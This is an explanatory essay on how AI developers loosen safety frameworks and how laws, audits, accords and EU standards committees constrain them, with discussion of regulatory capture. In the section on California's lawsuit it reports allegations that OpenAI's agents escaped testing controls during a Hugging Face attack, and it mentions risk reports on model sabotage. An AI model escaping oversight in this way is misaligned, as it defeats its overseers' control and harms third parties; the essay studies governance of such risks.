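A typical framework has four parts: a threshold (an ability that would make a model dangerous), a test for that ability, the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold, and someone who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass the filters, and security controls. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy doesn't specify the tests in advance. Anthropic stopped doing so in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed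 too often.

The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

Calder could loosen any of the four parts. It could raise Orrin's limit from 5 networks to 15, allow one try per network instead of ten, accept a weaker filter, or let the head of sales decide. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, shows that real revisions go in both directions:

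| Date | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after six months | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security had to withstand all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Security need not withstand any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Looser |
| February 2026 | System cards described individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months also assess overall risk and cover some internal models | Tighter |
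| April 2026 | The trust advised on the choice of outside reviewers | The trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review | Tighter |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance received unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees receive them; other cleared staff get a minimally redacted version | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic did not have to disclose every redaction in a public report | It must disclose each one | Tighter |

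A looser rule isn't always worse. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late before the October 2024 change, which it defended by arguing that a three-month schedule produced rushed tests. That may well be true, but the company was also relaxing a rule it had just broken. It narrowed the rule on insiders in the same month it first activated the safeguards in question. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model.

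### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It would have to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language when it took effect on 24 February. Firstpost quotes the company as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

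The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group. The old policy required more advanced models to have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights, but the new version only recommends this to the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, while Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions are hard to meet. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If Anthropic had four competitors with highly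 capable models, and each independently had a 70% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all four would do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

The old pledge also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

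In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds two more reasons in its announcement of the change:

- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
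- Governments had been slow to act, and some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible without their help. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Another argument for loosening the rules is that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has reached a threshold that triggers a costly pause. Removing the pause could make the company's reporting more honest.

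The critics mostly accept that competition is a real problem. Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal and a worrying Risk Report probably won't. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he prefers an open retreat to a silent one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but admits that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

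That impression was part of the pledge's value because employees, customers and lawmakers could plan around it. Anthropic did little to correct the impression. By its own account, the company restructured the policy before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied, so the pledge was never tested in the situation it was written for.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

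A developer can also change the thresholds. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a new one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

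Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July text, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Suppose progress continues at 1 unit a year but would have fallen to 0.3 units without AI tools because the easy discoveries are gone. AI would then be making research more than three times faster, but the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and it reasons that steady progress gives little reason to expect that. The definition is defensible for that purpose, but it would also let a company hand most of its research to AI without triggering the strictest row of its own policy.

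Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did not use the change to avoid scrutiny of that model. Risk Reports now also cover released models whether or not they cross a threshold. The episode is still a warning about thresholds in general, because a company learns how inconvenient a threshold is only as its models approach it, which is also when it has the best technical reasons to redefine it.

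### OpenAI and careless rivals

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

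The case for such a clause is that a strict safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose Calder's filter blocks 99% of hacking requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 60%. Hackers will use the rival's model, so Calder could lower its filter to 70%, annoy fewer legitimate customers and add little to the total risk. But if the rival then improves its filter to 95%, Calder's model becomes the hackers' best choice. None of the four conditions requires a company to tighten its safeguards again when the original reason for loosening them disappears. The clause also gives Calder an incentive to judge its rivals harshly, since their carelessness lets it loosen its own rules.

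Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked this clause and a change that made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI also tightened its rules in the same revision by promising to publish Safeguards Reports on how well its protections work. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it published rules for disclosing incidents that require it to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports.

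Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. With both companies' clauses in place, careful developers could raise each other's standards, but careless ones could also lead OpenAI to lower its own.

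### Change logs and outside graders

Anthropic's record is easy to criticise because the company publishes it. It keeps old versions of its policy online, summarises each change and gives reasons for most of them. In 2024 it also listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy, including tests that had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

Even a good log can be incomplete. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons with versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its log page has none with 3.0, a full rewrite that would have made a comparison hard to read. A summary can also omit small changes of wording. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic solicit "comprehensive internal feedback", so staff who wrote part of a report might also comment on it. In the log, Anthropic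 records an April change to how it uses internal feedback and describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. A reader would have to compare the texts to notice that "separate" was removed.

A log also lets people see a change only after the developer has decided on it. A notice period of, say, 60 days would let employees and outsiders object first. The delay would be a small burden on a developer changing a rule about distant risks, but a large one on a developer that has found a faulty safeguard and wants to fix it quickly. A sensible rule would delay only changes that loosen the framework.

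Outside groups that grade AI companies on their safety practices, such as the Future of Life Institute, can make it more embarrassing for a developer to loosen its rules. But graders have to choose whether to score what a company promises or what it is likely to do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy does badly on promises and arguably better on likely behavior. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of it but grew more positive as they studied it, mainly because they value the new Risk Reports and the published list of safety goals that came with them. Graders also depend on information that developers select. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must get an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

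### Boards and internal auditors

A board can refuse a change that the chief executive wants. Anthropic's rules require its board and trust to both explicitly approve the Risk Report when a decision to proceed relies in major part on the argument that the company's model is acceptable because rivals' models are just as dangerous. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and trust afterwards.

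The trust can block a Risk Report that relies on the argument about rivals, but it can only advise on changes to the policy. The board could therefore consult the trust and then amend the policy to remove its veto. To entrench a safeguard, a company would have to require the same body's consent both to the exception and to any change in the rule on exceptions.

Directors also need someone to tell them what is happening. An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that managers cannot suppress its findings. Listed companies and banks already have such teams. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible work at an AI developer into three levels:

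- A model-level audit checks the model and its tests, for instance whether Orrin's hacking score is sound. It gives the most direct evidence but is expensive, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly.
- A system-level audit checks the controls around the model, such as access rights, logs and incident response.
- A governance-level audit checks who can approve a release, override a safeguard or ignore a warning. It is the cheapest and causes the least delay.

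Governance-level auditing matters most here. Suppose Calder's managers raised Orrin's limit from 5 to 15 the week after Orrin scored 7. A model-level auditor could confirm that the score was correct and that Orrin passed, but a governance-level auditor would ask who changed the limit, when, and whether they had already seen the score.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which suggests that governance audits may go out of date sooner than Gomez and colleagues expect. They expect these audits to stay valid for longer because companies seldom change their governance structures. Most of Anthropic's changes were small, but an auditor who checked once a year would have found four of the five versions already replaced.

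Internal auditors are also employees, and Schuett, in an earlier analysis cited by Gomez and colleagues, doubts how independent they can be in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Hiring an outside firm reduces that problem but exposes more secrets. One compromise is to put a permanent head of audit in charge of outside specialists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice open. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

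Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The reviewer checks compliance and does not judge whether the outcome was safe. A company could loosen its rules and still pass such a review, as long as it followed the procedure for changing them.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 made some of these voluntary practices compulsory in California. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework covering its risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, among other things. It must review the framework at least once a year, and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1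 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies California's requirements that developers publish a framework, follow it and explain changes to it. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws make secret loosening illegal, but a developer can still loosen its rules in public. Neither law sets a specific limit, such as 5 networks out of 50. Calder could raise its limit to 15, release Orrin and publish a justification that few readers find convincing. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53 covers, though fines for several violations could add up.

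Developers can also get around the laws by keeping two frameworks. OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond them and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. There are good reasons for this, since a company would set fewer ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing them. But the legal duty to follow one's framework probably applies to the compliance document, so the more demanding promises may be covered only by the ban on misleading statements.

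The first public dispute came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". OpenAI denies any violation. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the case has not yet shown whether the state will enforce a developer's own framework against it.

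### Does California's lawsuit rest on broken promises?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies in part on promises made to the public, and it was brought under laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 and made two main legal claims, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices.

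In the second claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. News coverage of the suit does not mention SB 53 or a breach of the Preparedness Framework as its basis.

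OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

If the suit succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to keep their public promises, including any they left out of their compliance frameworks. They will also have a reason to promise less, because a company that says "we aim to monitor our tests" is harder to sue for deception than one that says "we monitor every test". The nuisance claim does not encourage weaker promises, because it concerns the danger itself and would apply even to a developer that had promised nothing.

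Some commitments are harder for a company to withdraw. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed with OpenAI when he approved its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can rewrite its framework alone, but presumably not this agreement. The agreement did not prevent the July attack, so requiring a committee does not guarantee that it will stop a risky test.

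### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for them, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Layer | What the companies pledged | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
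| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

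Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nothing in it is legally binding. National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, and companies do not have to publish audit results. Its structure resembles that used in banking, where managers run the controls, internal staff and outsiders test them, and directors oversee the process. In banking, however, a regulator can act if the directors do nothing.

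The companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. A company could therefore learn what its auditor is likely to find and then write a standard that it already meets, although the auditor could also help improve a weak draft.

Even with the standards in place, an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" takes the company's intentions as given. If Calder intends its filter to block 70% of hacking requests and it blocks 72%, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended without asking whether 70% is enough.

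The Accord leaves that question to the companies, which are to meet regularly to set standards. Shared standards could reduce the fear of careless rivals that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, but the companies could also agree to leave out a rule they all find inconvenient. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The signatories accept only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law.

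## Who writes the official standards, and can industry capture them?

Unlike the standards planned under the White House Accord, a European standard can carry legal weight, even though a private committee writes it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but many of these duties are loosely worded. Article 9, for example, requires that the risk left after precautions be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply with EU law.

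Suppose Calder adapts Orrin to rank job applicants and wants to sell the tool in Europe. Article 17 requires Calder to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. If Calder follows the harmonised standard for such systems, the authorities presume that it meets Article 17. If it doesn't, it has to show in some other way that its procedures are good enough. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out that most makers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. The standard may therefore be the only part of the check that people outside Calder helped to produce.

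### From a request to a legal presumption

The standard for quality management is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. It took the standard almost three and a half years to acquire legal effect:

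1. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.
2. JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI, drafted the text in a working group. Members of such a group speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and they have to reach consensus. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they don't draft, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.
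3. The draft went out for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. As Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national bodies could vote and comment. Seventeen partner organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), could only comment.
4. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
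5. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission assessed it against the AI Act and the original request.
6. The Commission published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect.

Only the last step creates the presumption. It also makes the harmonised standard part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott case of 2016.

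EN 18286 deals with procedures. Calder could have procedures for checking whether its tool discriminates against women, follow them all, and still sell a tool that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce.

### Late standards and a postponed law

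The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025. The cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard, which bears most directly on what "acceptable" means, was still a draft in May 2026, when it went out for enquiry. The enquiry on the cybersecurity standard began the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists publication for January 2027.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved a postponement in June. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late standards and partly to late arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment in the member states, so the duties might have been postponed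 even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time.

Still, a company that dislikes a rule can gain from a slow committee even if it wins no arguments there. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of delaying the work on purpose. None offered proof, and there is an innocent explanation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, notes that the request required participation well beyond large companies, and that writing a standard from scratch by consensus can take a long time.

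In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by skipping the formal vote on drafts that passed their enquiry and leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 apparently got its formal vote anyway, but the decision shows how delay can weaken a safeguard. A trade union that objected during the enquiry might not get an answer until after the standard had become law.

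### Presence, influence and capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. As *Regulatory Capture* (2026) summarises it, capture does not require corrupt regulators, because the incentives around them already favour industry. Suppose a weaker rule saves three companies $100 million each and costs 300 million people $1 each. The public loses as much as the companies gain, but with only $1 at stake, no citizen has reason to spend an afternoon on the rule, while each company has good reason to spend millions influencing it.

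Later researchers described other routes besides money. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, sort the direct ones into four groups, of which three matter most for standards:

- Companies can shape officials' incentives, for instance through donations or the prospect of a job.
- They can shape what officials know, by choosing which problems get attention, withholding awkward facts or burying people in documents.
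- They can benefit from a shared outlook. Officials who move in the same circles as engineers, or admire them, may come to see a problem as the engineers see it without anyone having pressed them.

Definitions of capture differ in how much they include. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture in the broad sense as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That would include almost any successful lobbying. Wei and colleagues count it as capture only when industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest.

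Calder has presence because its engineer sits on the committee. It has influence if she persuades the other members to raise the limit from 5 networks to 15. The public loses nothing if she has shown that the practice networks have become so easy that breaking into 15 of them now indicates no more danger than breaking into 5 did before. The change is capture if the committee made it because Calder wanted it and the higher limit lets a dangerous model through.

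Capture can also make rules stricter. Stigler was originally concerned that established companies would welcome rules that kept newcomers out. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes how companies can raise their rivals' costs in this way, helped by advocacy groups that sincerely want tighter control. Calder could support a test that costs $5 million, knowing that a start-up can't afford it. So the strictness of a standard isn't enough to show whether industry has captured it.

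### Counting the committee

The best-known figures on who writes Europe's AI standards come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and so has an interest in finding a lot of it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others whose involvement was clear from those people's posts, and checked a few other online sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

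The 55% figure counts consultants as industry, and without them the share is 38%. The group has an argument for including them, since consultants need not reveal their clients and its sources said large companies hire some of them to speak in countries where the company has no office. But some consultants may work for small firms or public bodies.

The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was 200, the industry share could be anywhere from 39% to about 68%, depending on how many of the missing 57 worked for corporations or consultancies. People who list their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, and consultants looking for clients have an obvious reason to list it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a far higher total of over 1,000 contributing experts, but that includes people working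 through the national bodies.

According to the Commission, JTC 21's own survey in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey and the campaigners' count could describe nearly the same committee, despite their different results. In the campaigners' sample, 65 people belonged to neither corporations nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the total would be 72 of 143, a bare majority. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission's account gives no response rate. In January 2025, the Commission itself had said that industry was "the majority of participants".

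The committee's secretariat did not answer the campaigners' request for a list. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC explained their confidentiality rules and listed the website and newsletter they had set up to inform the public, but gave no membership figures.

The evidence from national committees is firmer, because a few countries publish their membership lists. More than half of the French committee came from industry and 4% from civil society. Industry also held more than half of the 89 British seats, while civil society held 2. In the Netherlands, industry held 30 of 52 seats. The makeup of these committees matters more than that of the working groups, because the committees decide how their countries vote.

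All this is evidence only of presence, and it measures even that poorly because many members do little. An officer of one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. If that is typical, one diligent trade unionist or one diligent engineer from Calder among the five could matter more than dozens of inactive company representatives.

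### The fight over a ready-made standard

Finding influence requires looking at what happened to a text. The clearest case concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that predates EN 18286. An expert who worked on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had made a "big push" to use it for Article 17. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and also served as JTC 21's editor on the subject.

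Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved money for companies that already followed it, and a single global standard has obvious advantages. But in the international text, risk means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, Calder could have weighed the danger of rejecting qualified applicants against the profit from selling its tool sooner.

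JTC 21's experts went through the text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and rewrote the rest. The Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and judged it unsuitable for Article 17. If the anonymous expert's account is right, companies tried to steer the standard and largely failed, at least on this point. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and the late standards then became a reason to postpone the law, so companies that lost the argument over the text may still have benefited.

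### What insiders and newspapers describe

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, mostly with Americans. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed each of them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

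Interviewees singled out agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and control over information in nine. They identified donations and gifts as important in only four. To explain why information is so useful to companies, a former congressional staffer compared arguing with them over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows them far better and can always produce more. Most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

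Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews show which kinds of influence well-placed people noticed but don't measure how well each kind worked. The sample was not random, the list may have prompted some answers, and company staff might have disputed the answers. There were also few AI rules to capture in early 2024.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards committee work for years, says drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy can set the agenda. AI developers are now producing material that could be used this way. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments describes its members' current practices and notes that no prescribed standards exist yet. A committee writing such a standard will probably start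 from documents like this. Someone has to write the first draft, and the developers' practices may be good, but a committee that starts with their idea of "minimum" access has to argue for anything beyond it.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on newspapers instead. They defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading existing laws or interpreting them in contested ways. Journalists reported a lot of such conduct around these events, but the count doesn't show how often it changed a rule. Some of the cases would not meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, since breaking copyright law, for example, doesn't in itself mean that a company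 has captured the people who wrote the law.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

For general-purpose models such as Orrin, the EU chose a voluntary Code of Practice, which is quicker to produce than a standard. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers copyright, training data, incident reporting and, for the most capable models, external evaluation.

The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting of the EU AI Code, and more than 1,000 participants could give feedback. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected to this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access*. They say it gave Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI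 Code*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code.

The separate workshops are well documented and show that access was unequal. They probably led to influence too, since companies seldom send staff to meetings they expect to be useless. Showing capture would require tracing a clause through its drafts, finding out who objected to it and when the chairs changed it, and judging whether the reason for the change was good. For example, a developer's claim that a proposed test would take nine months might be an excuse or a fact the chairs needed to know, and published minutes would help readers tell which.

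Spending figures have the same limit, because they measure effort rather than results. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts EU lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over €35 million in 2025, a total that covers lobbying on all of the EU's technology rules.

### Why committees need company engineers

The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes specialist knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Specialist knowledge does matter here. A committee of lawyers might require Calder's hiring tool to keep "complete records". An engineer would ask whether that includes the version of the model, its settings and the exact instructions it received. Without those details, nobody could later reproduce a rejected applicant's ranking.

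Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies, correctly, that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems. The campaigners also ask that participants disclose whom they work for, which is easier to grant because a disclosure rule need not exclude anyone.

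Companies also don't all want the same thing. A hospital supplier that builds a product on Orrin benefits if the standard requires Calder to document the model properly, while Calder would prefer to leave that work to the supplier. More than half of the corporate representatives in the campaigners' count worked for European companies, in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and nearly a quarter worked for American ones. Disagreements among companies can protect the public, but only when some company's interest coincides with the public's, and no company on the committee loses money if a hiring tool is slightly unfair to everyone over fifty.

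### Seats, votes and grants

EU law guarantees small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a voice in standard-setting. Each group has an EU-funded organisation to represent it, but none of the four organisations can vote. A multinational can indirectly increase its influence by joining the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees have regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present the position agreed by their national committee.

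Balanced seats would do little about this while participants' employers stay hidden. In JTC 21's meetings, members see only a person's name and country. Requiring everyone to state their employer, and consultants their clients, would cost almost nothing and would let a chair count seven colleagues as one voice when judging consensus. A client that wants to help write a law has a weak claim to anonymity, even though consultants would object that their contracts are confidential.

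Funding civil society seems to help. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental organisation mostly observes. Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU, which has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. A participant from another non-profit told the campaigners that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

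Nobody has tested whether these seats change the text. A study could compare the civil-society comments on a draft with the final version and count how many the committee accepted on each subject. The committee holds the records needed, but outsiders can't get them.

### The Commission's power to say no

The Commission decides whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal, so it can refuse one that industry has written to suit itself. It hired the consultancy EY to assess drafts of some earlier standards. EY has clients in the technology industry and staff on JTC 21, and the Commission has confirmed that it will use its own experts for the AI standards instead of the firm. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Their checklist includes whether a standard leaves room for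 arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests.

This is probably the strongest of the existing safeguards, and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission will use it. But the Commission can only check a standard against the law, and says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Where the law says only that risk must be "acceptable", a lenient limit and a strict one might both pass. Parliament and the member states can object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

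Rejecting a late standard also delays it further. With a deadline approaching, the Commission may have to choose between accepting a weak standard and having none. The AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. If it had a specification ready for each overdue standard, companies would gain much less from delay. To write these specifications, it would need more technical staff and would have to ask companies for much of the information they now give JTC 21.

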